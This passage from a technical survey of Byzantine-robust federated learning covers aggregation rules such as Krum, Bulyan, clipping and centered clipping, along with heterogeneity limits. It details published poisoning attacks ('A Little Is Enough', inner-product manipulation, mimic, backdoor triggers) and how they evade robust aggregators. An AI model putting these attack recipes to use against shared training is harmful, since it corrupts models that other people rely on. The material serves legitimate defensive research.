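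Kardam's guarantee also requires fewer than a third of the nodes to be Byzantine, a limit that *Zeno++* (2019) criticizes as stricter than the usual half. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) argues that asynchronous training should be assessed by the share of hostile updates rather than hostile nodes, since fast nodes contribute more updates.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Averaging is popular because it reduces noise. The average of 100 honest gradients is ten times less noisy than a single one, and Krum loses most of that benefit because it keeps only one gradient. The trimmed mean discards less, but in the five-node example it still discarded two honest values, A's 5 and D's 5.

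*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the NIPS version of the Krum paper, reports experiments in which Krum lagged far behind averaging when no nodes were Byzantine and was useful only when a third of them were. This troubled one peer reviewer, who couldn't think of a case in which an engineer would want Krum. Another reviewer noted that the Multi-Krum experiment set $m$ to the number of honest nodes, which a real server wouldn't know. The trimmed mean, Krum and Kardam all need an estimate of how many nodes are Byzantine. Overestimating the number wastes honest nodes' work, and underestimating it voids the guarantee.

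Krum also needs more computation. Averaging takes about $nd$ operations, while Krum compares every pair of gradients and takes about $n^2(d + \log n)$. With 100 nodes that is roughly 100 times as much work for the server.

Later rules need less computation. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proposes that a good rule should return the exact average when there are no Byzantine nodes, and its error should grow gradually as their share rises. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) presents a rule called Multi-Bulyan, which needs computation that grows only linearly with the number of parameters and learns about as fast as averaging when almost all nodes are honest. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports only a marginal loss of accuracy without attacks, and a running time that grows almost linearly. The reviewer's objection is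 therefore much weaker than it was in 2017.

### Capping the length of each gradient

A simpler defence keeps the average but limits how long each gradient can be. This is *clipping*, which *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{Clip}_\tau(V) = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|V\|}\right) V$$

Gradients longer than the cap $\tau$ shrink to length $\tau$ without changing direction, and shorter ones stay the same. The result is no longer a linear combination of what the nodes sent, so the proof that one node controls it doesn't apply.

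The cap can be the median length, as in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025). The five gradients have lengths of 5.1, 3.6, 4.5, 5.4 and 38.2, so the cap is 5.1. This shortens D's gradient slightly and E's to (−3.6, −3.6). The average is then (1.63, 1.66), which points in almost the same direction as the honest average but is only 55% as long.

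If each node's gradient is capped at $\tau$, $f$ of the $n$ nodes together contribute at most $f\tau/n$ to the average. El Mhamdi's argument from amplitude therefore does not hold for any platform that caps each account's gradient, even if the platform uses none of the robust rules.

The capped average is still biased. If the four honest nodes all sent (3, 3), the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum would all return exactly (3, 3). A capped average could return (1.8, 1.8), because E's gradient still counts. A fixed cap also becomes too high late in training, when honest gradients shrink. With a cap of 5.1, E could stall the five-node system while the honest gradients still have a length of about 1.3. A very low cap would limit honest nodes too.

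*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) addresses this by recalculating the cap every round. It clips the $k = \lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f) \rfloor$ longest gradients to the length of the next longest, then applies a robust rule. The paper proves that this clipping preserves the rule's guarantee and leaves no hostile gradient longer than the longest honest one.

Clipping can also protect a robust rule when the server samples only a few nodes per round, since a sample may contain a Byzantine majority. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) simulates an attacker who behaves honestly until Byzantine nodes form a majority of the sample. The method without clipping failed to converge. In a separate test with 20 nodes, 5 of them hostile, the method did as well or better with clipping than without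 it, though according to the thesis, other attacks might hurt the clipped version more.

Once every gradient has a similar maximum length, an attacker's influence depends mainly on how many nodes it controls. To cancel out 100 honest viewers who all push the same way at full strength, an attacker needs 100 accounts. An attacker with fewer nodes can instead send gradients of ordinary length that differ from the honest ones by no more than honest nodes differ from each other. The cap doesn't affect these gradients, and they can also get past the median and Krum.

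## Attacks that hide inside honest disagreement

A neural network has many regions where the loss is almost flat, and in some of them the model is useless. Krum's convergence theorem doesn't establish which region training will reach, so an attacker who can't prevent convergence may still influence where training ends up. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) raised this objection in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. It applied to the robust rules of the time, including Krum, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had helped to design. Their attack becomes stronger as models get larger.

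### How small differences add up

Suppose an honest gradient typically deviates from the honest average by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between an honest gradient and the average is then about

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \cdots + \sigma^2} = \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

A Byzantine node can send the honest average with a single coordinate changed by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. This false gradient is as far from the average as a typical honest one. The change is $10\sigma$ with 100 parameters and $1{,}000\sigma$ with 1,000,000. Honest noise would almost never move a coordinate that far. If it follows a normal distribution, the largest deviation among a million coordinates is usually about $5\sigma$.

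Krum does even worse than this suggests. It compares gradients with each other, and two honest gradients are about $1.41\sigma\sqrt{d}$ apart because both are noisy. The false gradient has no noise outside the chosen coordinate. If the attacker changes that coordinate by half the available amount, the false gradient is about $1.12\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from each honest one. Krum selects it because it is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. In a model with a million parameters, the chosen coordinate is then wrong by $500\sigma$.

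El Mhamdi and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The models had roughly 80,000 and one million parameters, so $\sqrt{d}$ was about 280 and 1,000. They rated the attack's effectiveness from strong to "utmost".

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean would stop a single huge value because they handle each coordinate separately. Krum uses only the total distance.

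### Bulyan

The 2018 paper's own defence, Bulyan, combines the two approaches:

1. The server runs Krum on all $n$ gradients and moves the winner to a shortlist.
2. It runs Krum again on the remaining gradients, and repeats this until the shortlist has $n - 2f$ members.
3. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to that median.

With seven nodes, one of them Byzantine, for instance, the server shortlists five gradients and averages three values per coordinate. The false gradient may well reach the shortlist, but its huge value is far from the median, so the server drops that value.

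Bulyan requires $n \geq 4f + 3$, so more than three quarters of the nodes must be honest, whereas Krum needs only slightly more than half. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan shrinks the attacker's leeway in any one coordinate to the order of $s/\sqrt{d}$, where $s$ is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. Since $s$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, this leeway is about $\sigma$, the ordinary disagreement between honest nodes. In their experiments, Bulyan trained models as if the server had used only honest gradients, although each node had to compute its gradient from a larger sample.

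### A little in every coordinate

An error of $\sigma$ in one coordinate is harmless, but Bulyan's bound allows such an error in every coordinate at once. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this. All the hostile nodes send the same gradient, whose value in coordinate $j$ is

$$\mu_j + z\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the honest average, $\sigma_j$ is the honest spread and $z$ is a small number. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's gradients. If the nodes' data are alike, the hostile nodes can compute honest gradients first and estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from those.

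To choose $z$, the attacker works out how far the median can move. Suppose the attacker controls 24 of 50 nodes. A majority requires two more, so the attacker picks a value that about two honest nodes will exceed by chance, which puts the hostile value in the middle of the list. Baruch and colleagues calculated $z = 1.75$ for this case, but they counted the expected outliers among all 50 nodes, when only 26 are honest. The corrected formula in *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives about 1.43. An honest node might easily send either value.

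Their experiments used 51 nodes and the same kinds of model as the 2018 paper. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where the model was 59.6% accurate without an attack. In the first test, a fifth of the nodes shifted every parameter by $1\sigma$. In the second, 24% of the nodes stayed within $0.2\sigma$ and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model misclassify any image with a bright square in one corner.

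| Rule | Share of accuracy lost in the first test | Backdoor success in the second test | Accuracy on normal images in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Averaging with no defense did best in both tests. If 24% of the nodes shift their values by $1.5\sigma$, the average moves by only $0.36\sigma$, whereas Krum may select a hostile gradient and use it unchanged. Even with 5% of the nodes hostile, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. Averaging is still unsafe, because a single hostile node can control the result completely. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could use one node for this older attack on averaging and the rest for the new one.

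These results are consistent with the proofs. Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be more than $\eta$ times as long as the noise, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same factor for Bulyan. With 51 nodes, 12 of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 23. Few nodes in a real system compute gradients that precise, so in practice the guarantee usually doesn't apply.

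### Turning the update around

The other attack of 2019 targets the sign of the inner product between the server's update and the true gradient, which decides whether the loss falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, observed that a rule can keep its output close to the honest average and still get the direction wrong. When the honest average is short, a vector that points the opposite way can be close to it. In their attack, called inner-product manipulation, every hostile node sends

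$$-\varepsilon \bar{V}$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average of the honest gradients and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number.

A large $\varepsilon$ is effective against the median. In a one-parameter example from the paper, three honest nodes send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average to 0.1, and two hostile nodes send −4 and −2. The hostile values shift the median to −0.1, which an honest node sent but which has the wrong sign.

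A small $\varepsilon$ works against Krum. Six honest nodes send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three hostile nodes all send −0.1. Each hostile value's nearest neighbours are the other two hostile values, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304. Krum therefore returns −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

Xie and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes, 12 of them hostile in the test of the median and 11 in the test of Krum. The median failed for every positive $\varepsilon$ they tried. Krum failed when $\varepsilon$ was small or equal to 1, but withstood larger values. That explains why Krum had passed its inventors' test, in which the attacker sent a very long vector in the opposite direction.

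The attack needs nearly half of the nodes in these experiments, far more than the 20% in the CIFAR-10 accuracy test by Baruch and colleagues. It also exploits a known gap in the theory, since Krum's guarantee does not hold near a minimum, where the gradient is small compared with its noise. For the median with 12 hostile nodes out of 25, Xie and colleagues prove that the attack can succeed once the true gradient is below about $0.29\sigma$ in every coordinate.

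### Using memory

If the server defends itself by accepting only gradients very close to the centre, it will also reject unusual honest ones. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained models on a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to another, and so on. Even with no attacker, models trained using Krum, the median or the geometric median learned only the two most common classes and reached at most 75% accuracy.

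A server can detect a small, steady push more easily over many rounds. Honest noise points in a different direction each round and largely cancels out, so its sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, while the sum of a steady push grows like $T$. Suppose an attacker pushes by $0.1\sigma$ per round. After 100 rounds, the accumulated push and one node's accumulated noise are both about $10\sigma$. After 10,000 rounds, the noise adds up to about $100\sigma$ and the push to $1{,}000\sigma$. A tiny push can therefore ruin a model, but a server that keeps records can also notice it.

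None of the rules discussed so far in this section keeps such records. The same paper proves that any rule which ignores which node sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error that never disappears, however long training lasts. The error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share, $\sigma^2$ is now the total variance of an honest gradient, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

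To see why, imagine two situations. In one, every node is honest, but a tenth of the gradients each round come from a rare kind of example, and a different set of nodes happens to draw it each time. In the other, the rare examples don't exist, and the same tenth of the nodes invent such gradients in every round. A server without memory receives the same collection of gradients in both cases. The correct model is different in each case, so the server must get at least one wrong.

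The remedy is *momentum*. Each node sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_{i,t} = (1 - \beta)V_{i,t} + \beta m_{i,t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients, which reduces honest noise to a tenth of its size or less. If a hostile node always adds $1\sigma$, averaging does not shrink that push, because it is the same each time. The hostile node is now at least ten times further from the honest mean than a typical honest node, so a robust rule can deal with it.

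The paper combines momentum with a new rule, *centered clipping*. Instead of each gradient's length, it limits how far each node's vector can be from the previous round's result, $v$:

$$F = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)(m_i - v)$$

No node can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. Suppose the previous result was (3, 3), four honest nodes still send (3, 3), and $\tau$ is 0.5. A fifth, hostile node can then move the result by at most 0.1. With ordinary clipping, the same node could move it to (1.8, 1.8).

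Karimireddy and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes, of which 5 were hostile, or 11 in the tests of inner-product manipulation. Momentum helped nearly every rule, and centered clipping did best in almost all the tests. Against both 2019 attacks, its results were very close to those of training without an attacker. The theorem is much weaker than these results. It covers centered clipping only when at most 10% of nodes are Byzantine, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce.

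Memory also works only if hostile nodes keep their identities. If different nodes can be hostile in each round, the impossibility proof applies to every method, including those with memory. One proposed solution is to register participants in advance, which is reasonable for a group of hospitals but harder for a platform where anyone can abandon one account and open another.

### Looking in every direction

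A server could also expose a small shift in every coordinate by checking the diagonal direction along which the shifts add up, as well as each coordinate. A million shifts of $1\sigma$ amount to a move of $1{,}000\sigma$ along that diagonal. If the noise in different coordinates is independent, honest gradients vary by only about $1\sigma$ in that direction, so the hostile nodes would be clearly visible.

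*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls aggregators "strong" if they compare gradients along all directions, and classes Krum, the median and the geometric median as "weak". The error bounds of strong rules do not grow with $d$, which in principle removes the $\sqrt{d}$ leeway. But there are infinitely many directions, and finding the suspicious one takes a lot of computation when gradients are long. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) exploited this bottleneck with an attack called HIDRA, which made the error of practical versions of strong rules depend on the number of dimensions again.

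*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* introduces a strong aggregation rule that is fast enough for neural networks, and reports that it nullifies many existing attacks. The 2025 watermarking paper uses this rule but still had to divide large layers into parts. An attacker could try to spread a shift across the parts so that it looks small in each.

Large models may also favour the attacker in a way that better filtering does not address. Hoang (2024) points out in *The poison of dimensionality* that in high dimensions each honest gradient is nearly perpendicular to the direction the model should move. Honest gradients therefore mostly cancel one another, while an attacker can point all the hostile ones the same way. If the server caps every gradient at length 1, the honest average has an expected length of at most $12/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of parameters, or 0.012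 for a million parameters. At that size, an attacker under the same cap may need only slightly more than 1% of the contributions, rather than as many nodes as there are honest ones.

For linear and logistic regression, Hoang proves that poisoners can make any model they like a resting point of training, even with the geometric median or clipping, if

$$D \geq 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of honest examples and $P$ the number of poisoned ones. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the limit is about 1.7 million parameters. The proof assumes that honest examples are spread evenly in all directions, which real text and images are not. At that size it also requires about 150 billion honest examples, and with fewer it needs a larger share of poison. So the theorem doesn't give a safe size for neural networks, but it is a good reason to doubt that capping lengths is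 enough.

### Tests since 2025

Both 2019 attacks are now standard tests. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for this research, includes them, as does *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026). In the 2026 paper, the attacker adjusts the strength of inner-product manipulation every round to push the server's result as far as possible from the honest average.

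Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 settings. On MNIST, the two 2019 attacks were among the three most effective gradient attacks. The comparison used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same datasets as the 2018 paper, so it provides little evidence about modern language models.

Defences that process whole gradients require a lot of computation for language models, because the server's work grows with the size of the model. *FedLNS* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models trained by federated learning, notes that Multi-Krum, the median and clipping all process complete updates.

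*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiments, on language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each machine held a few of the model's layers and passed its outputs to the machines holding the next layers. The attackers corrupted these outputs, which no server averages. Trusted machines between the layers kept a running average of past outputs and flagged any that were too far from it.

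One attack was based on *A Little Is Enough*. When it corrupted the signals passed forward through a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it raised the final loss from 3.82 to about 7.68. With monitoring, the loss was 3.83 and the system caught every attacker. The same attack on the gradients passed backward did less damage but was harder to detect. The final loss was 4.18 without monitoring and 3.94 with it. The system caught 79% of the attackers, after an average of 211 training steps.

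Keeping a running average also mattered here. In a test where attackers sent outdated signals, a version that compared each signal only with the current average flagged so many honest machines that fewer than a quarter of those flagged were hostile, and the loss rose to 6.25. With the running average, the system made no mistakes and the loss was 3.83. It also withstood an attacker who knew the method and kept a similar running average. On the model with 4 billion parameters, it missed almost a third of the attackers, but the loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack.

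Defences that combine memory with a good rule can largely withstand the 2019 attacks on small image models, as long as hostile nodes are a minority and can't change identity. The evidence for large language models is encouraging but narrower. Dolatabadi and colleagues relied on trusted monitors and a 1,000-step warm-up with only honest machines, and in most tests only a quarter of the attackers acted at once. They also assumed that nobody cheated when machines averaged their parameter gradients, so their results don't show how well Krum, Bulyan or centered clipping would protect that step in a model of this size.

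## When honest nodes disagree: limits no defence can pass

Momentum works because honest noise changes from round to round and cancels out, but differences of opinion persist. If one user always completes the phrase "vaccines are" with "safe" and another always writes "dangerous", their gradients will still point in different directions after a thousand rounds.

Two users who disagree about vaccines would still disagree however much data they supplied, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues call *fundamental heterogeneity*. *Empirical heterogeneity* arises when each user supplies only a few examples. Two people with identical views will send different gradients if one wrote about tennis this week and the other about vaccines. In a model with $d$ parameters, the gradient from a user with $m$ examples typically differs from that user's long-run average by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$, where $\sigma$ is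 the spread of a single example's gradient in each coordinate. This gap shrinks as each user supplies more data.

Theorists usually measure both kinds together, as the average squared distance between honest gradients $g_i$ and their mean $\bar{g}_H$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|g_i - \bar{g}_H\|^2 \leq G^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest nodes, and a larger $G$ allows more disagreement.

### Two explanations for the same answers

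Suppose ten users complete "vaccines are". Eight write "safe" and two write "dangerous". The server knows that up to two of the ten are Byzantine, and it wants to learn what share of the honest users write "dangerous". At least two explanations fit:

- The two who wrote "dangerous" are poisoners. All eight honest users wrote "safe", so the correct share is 0%.
- The two who wrote "dangerous" are sincere, and two of the accounts that wrote "safe" are fake. Two of the eight honest users wrote "dangerous", so the correct share is 25%.

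The server receives the same ten answers under both explanations, so any share it outputs will be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points under one of them. More computation or longer training would not help, because the answers contain no evidence for one explanation over the other.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the general version for $N$ nodes, of which $f$ are Byzantine, when every node's vector lies within a distance $\Delta$ of the origin. Let $u$ be a vector of length one. Suppose $N - f$ nodes send $-\Delta u$ and the other $f$ send $\Delta u$. If the larger group is the honest one, the honest mean is $-\Delta u$. But the honest nodes could also be the $f$ dissenters and $N - 2f$ of the others, and then the honest mean is

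$$\frac{f\Delta u - (N-2f)\Delta u}{N-f} = -\Delta u + \frac{2f}{N-f}\Delta u$$

The two possible means are $2f\Delta/(N-f)$ apart. No estimate can be closer than half that distance to both, so every method has an error of at least

$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

for one of the two honest groups. In the vaccine example, answers range from 0 to 1, so $\Delta$ is half of that range, or 0.5. The formula gives $2/8 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, as before.

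This result about estimating a mean also applies to learning. In the film-rating example from the start, the best prediction is the mean of the honest ratings, so a method that could always learn securely could also estimate any mean securely.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove a similar limit for training itself. Under any algorithm, the squared length of the gradient at the end of training can be on the order of $(f/N)\,G^2$.

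In practice, robust rules side with the majority. Most recent proofs limit a rule's squared error to $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest gradients, whichever $N - f$ nodes are honest. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that if $N - f$ nodes agree exactly, the rule must therefore return their value. Suppose eight users write "safe" and two write "dangerous". A rule that allows for two Byzantine nodes must return exactly 0% for "dangerous", although the correct answer is 20% if nobody is lying. The same rule would ignore two doctors who wrote "safe" among eight people who wrote "dangerous". *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a server may reject honest outliers in this way, or accept malicious updates because they resemble honest outliers.

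### One malicious user in a thousand

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model that has $10^{12}$ parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They assume that $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{d}$, which is $10^6$ here. One thousandth of that is 1,000, so they conclude that no method can guarantee a squared error below $1{,}000^2$, or $10^6$.

The error of 1,000 is large mainly because the model is large. It is only a thousandth of $\Delta$. Spread evenly over all the parameters, it would shift each coordinate of the gradient by 0.001, while honest users typically differ by about 1 per coordinate. In the vaccine example, one malicious user in a thousand would leave the share of "dangerous" uncertain by only 0.05 percentage points.

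Such an error could still do harm if an attacker concentrated it on one topic. Malicious users can also make up a much larger share of the people answering one question than of the platform as a whole. If only ten people answer a question and two of them are poisoners, the limit is again 12.5 points.

The weakest step in the calculation is the choice of $\Delta$. Vectors have a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ when each coordinate varies by about 1. If the coordinates vary independently, the vectors point in many directions and differ by only about 1 along any given line. In the proof, however, every vector lies at one of the two ends of a single line. The example therefore combines a length typical of ordinary data with a worst-case alignment.

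Without that alignment, if the honest vectors have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all vectors are hostile, the error can be kept to the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for any number of parameters $d$, according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). *Beyond Catoni* (2023) finds that the best achievable error in high dimensions is about $2\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For one malicious user in a thousand and $\sigma = 1$, that is 0.063. The 2019 survey also shows that the geometric median can have an error of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is 1,000 in this case. The example is therefore a fair warning about the geometric median but is little evidence about the best possible rule.

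The small figure assumes an unlimited supply of honest vectors. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives an efficient method that needs at least on the order of $d \log d$ vectors, or tens of trillions for this model. It also notes that an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/N}$ is unavoidable even without an attacker. With two billion users, that is about $22\sigma$. Language data may make estimation harder still. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that the lengths of its gradients follow a power law, so a few honest gradients are far longer than the rest. The real vulnerability of a trillion-parameter model probably lies between the two figures, but neither theorem determines where.

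### Mixing gradients before filtering them

If all honest nodes have plenty of the same kind of data, $G$ is close to zero and the limit almost disappears. When their data differ, a defence can at best approach the limit, and the older rules remain far from it.

Robust aggregation rules can fail even when every node is honest. Suppose slightly more than half of the nodes send 1 and the rest send −1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return 1. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 honest nodes. They made some digits rarer than others and sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the nodes. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%.

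They also devised an attack called *mimic*, in which the hostile nodes all copy one honest node. A server can't filter out these gradients as abnormal, because each is identical to an honest one. The copies make one node's data count several times over. With 5 hostile nodes out of 25, accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, compared with 92.7% for averaging.

In their remedy, *bucketing*, the server shuffles the gradients, divides them into small groups called buckets, averages each bucket and gives these averages to the robust rule. The averages differ less from one another than the original gradients. With two gradients per bucket, accuracy against the mimic attack rose to 53.2% for Krum and 78.6% for the median. The geometric median improved from 78.9% to 91.2%, nearly as good as averaging.

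However, one hostile gradient contaminates its whole bucket. Grouping 25 nodes in pairs gives 13 buckets, and 5 hostile nodes can contaminate 5 of them. Grouping the nodes in threes gives only 9 buckets, so the same 5 hostile nodes can contaminate a majority.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random grouping with *nearest-neighbour mixing*. The server replaces each gradient with the average of the $N - f$ gradients closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. With 17 nodes, 4 of them hostile, each gradient becomes an average of 13. The table gives the paper's results for that case on MNIST, with the data divided very unevenly. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across five attacks, since an attacker can choose the most damaging one. Without hostile nodes, ordinary training reached 98.0%.

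| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing is clearly the best of the three, but even its best result is 19 points below training without an attack. Allouah and colleagues call the method optimal, which here means within a constant factor of the limit. They prove that mixing brings a rule's $\kappa$ down to at most

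$$\frac{8f}{N-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

With 10 Byzantine nodes out of 100, this guarantee can't be better than 0.89, about seven times the minimum of 0.125 that applies to every rule.

Both techniques add computation and can lower the share of Byzantine nodes that a rule tolerates, according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026). Clipping the longest gradients first may help. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* reports that clipping raised worst-case accuracy from about 15% to more than 85% in a test with ten honest nodes, one hostile node and extremely uneven data.

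### When an honest majority is not enough

The measure $G$ has a flaw of its own. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$. One node's gradient is always $\theta$ and another's is always 0. The variance between them is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does, so no value of $G$ is large enough. This happens in ordinary linear regression. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, therefore called the earlier limits "essentially vacuous" and let disagreement grow with the overall gradient:

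$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|g_i - \bar{g}_H\|^2 \leq G^2 + B^2\|\bar{g}_H\|^2$$

With this measure, the error they calculated for an MNIST model was far smaller than the earlier theory implied. But they also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac{f}{N} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The limit is the familiar half if $B$ is zero, but only a quarter if $B^2 = 2$. In the paper's experiment, each node held images of a single digit, and all four rules in the table failed once more than a quarter of the nodes were hostile, even with nearest-neighbour mixing.

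Work since then has confirmed that the limit is real. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the error into a part that further training removes and a part that no amount of training removes. For the kind of loss that neural networks have, their method matches the lower limits on both parts, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that the permanent part is of the order of

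$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}$$

Momentum removes a similar term caused by noise, but not this one. With 10 Byzantine nodes out of 100 and an ideal rule, the permanent error is about $0.125\,G^2$ if $B = 0$ and about $0.25\,G^2$ if $B^2 = 4$. At $B^2 = 8$ there is no guarantee.

A model large enough to fit every honest node's data at once can avoid the limit. Honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so $G$ is zero, and hostile gradients stand out more as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the true optimum in this case if the Byzantine share is small enough. They expect the condition to hold in most realistic settings.

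That is plausible for handwritten digits, since people mostly agree on what a 7 looks like. It is much less plausible for completing the phrase "vaccines are", because no single set of probabilities fits both a user who always writes "safe" and one who always writes "dangerous". A model that knew who was typing could fit both, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that it would be memorising what individuals say.

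The server could also use outside information. All these proofs assume that the server cannot choose between two explanations, but a set of trusted examples could allow it to. Ruan and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis because clean data are often unavailable. A platform could use medical references for vaccine safety, but it has nothing comparable for the greatest tennis player of all time, another of the phrases that El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss.

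### Why larger models may be easier to poison

Poisoners can exploit empirical heterogeneity even when all honest nodes agree on the answers. By Hoang's theorem, $P$ poisoned examples among $H$ honest ones can defeat a model with $D \geq 169H^2/P^2$ parameters, even when one true model labels all the honest examples.

The attack on the geometric median shows where this formula comes from. The poisoners choose a target model and submit examples that it fits perfectly, so their gradients are zero at that model. Every honest gradient pulls the geometric median away from zero with equal strength, but in high dimensions these pulls mostly cancel out. Their sum has length at most roughly $12H/\sqrt{D}$. If that is less than $P$, the median stays at zero and training stops at the target model. Rearranging gives $D \geq 144H^2/P^2$, and the theorem's larger constant allows for chance variation.

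Hoang's experiments used the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which the theorem doesn't cover. With 5,000 honest examples, adding parameters to a linear regression first reduced the error and then increased it. Two poisoned examples were enough to seriously damage the trimmed mean, and the best model size fell as poison increased. Linear classifiers of MNIST images followed the same pattern with at most 1% poison.

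These attackers sent whatever gradients they liked. In a linear model, for any gradient there is an example that produces it, but that example may need enormous input values, which a real image can't have because its range of brightness is limited. Hoang describes the results as "far from conclusive".

Combining each source's examples into one gradient before applying a robust rule would be a partial remedy. Hoang conjectures that the safe model size would then grow in proportion to the number of examples per source, so 100 examples each would allow a model 100 times larger. Poisoners would also need to control many sources instead of many examples. But disagreement among the sources about the answers would still leave training vulnerable.

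The attack also depends on choosing the inputs, and Hoang estimates that poisoners who can change only the labels do about $\sqrt{D}$ times less harm. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that, against such attackers, plain averaging achieves the best possible order of error when honest nodes' data differ enough. In that case, robust rules do not always outperform averaging, so replacing it with one could make a system worse.

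## What an attacker must control: a machine or only its data

Most of the attacks described so far require sending false gradients, which an attacker who controls only accounts or web pages cannot do. How far the results apply to online platforms therefore depends on how much harm an attacker can do with data alone.

A hostile machine can send any gradient, including any that poisoned data would produce, so a defence that withstands arbitrary gradients from a node also withstands poisoned data from it. The converse is less obvious, because there may be no data that produce the gradient an attacker wants. In the film-rating example, no rating between 1 and 5 produces a gradient of +1000.

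### Turning a false gradient into false data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that the converse does hold in some systems. They study personalised learning, in which each user $n$ has a model $\theta_n$ and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

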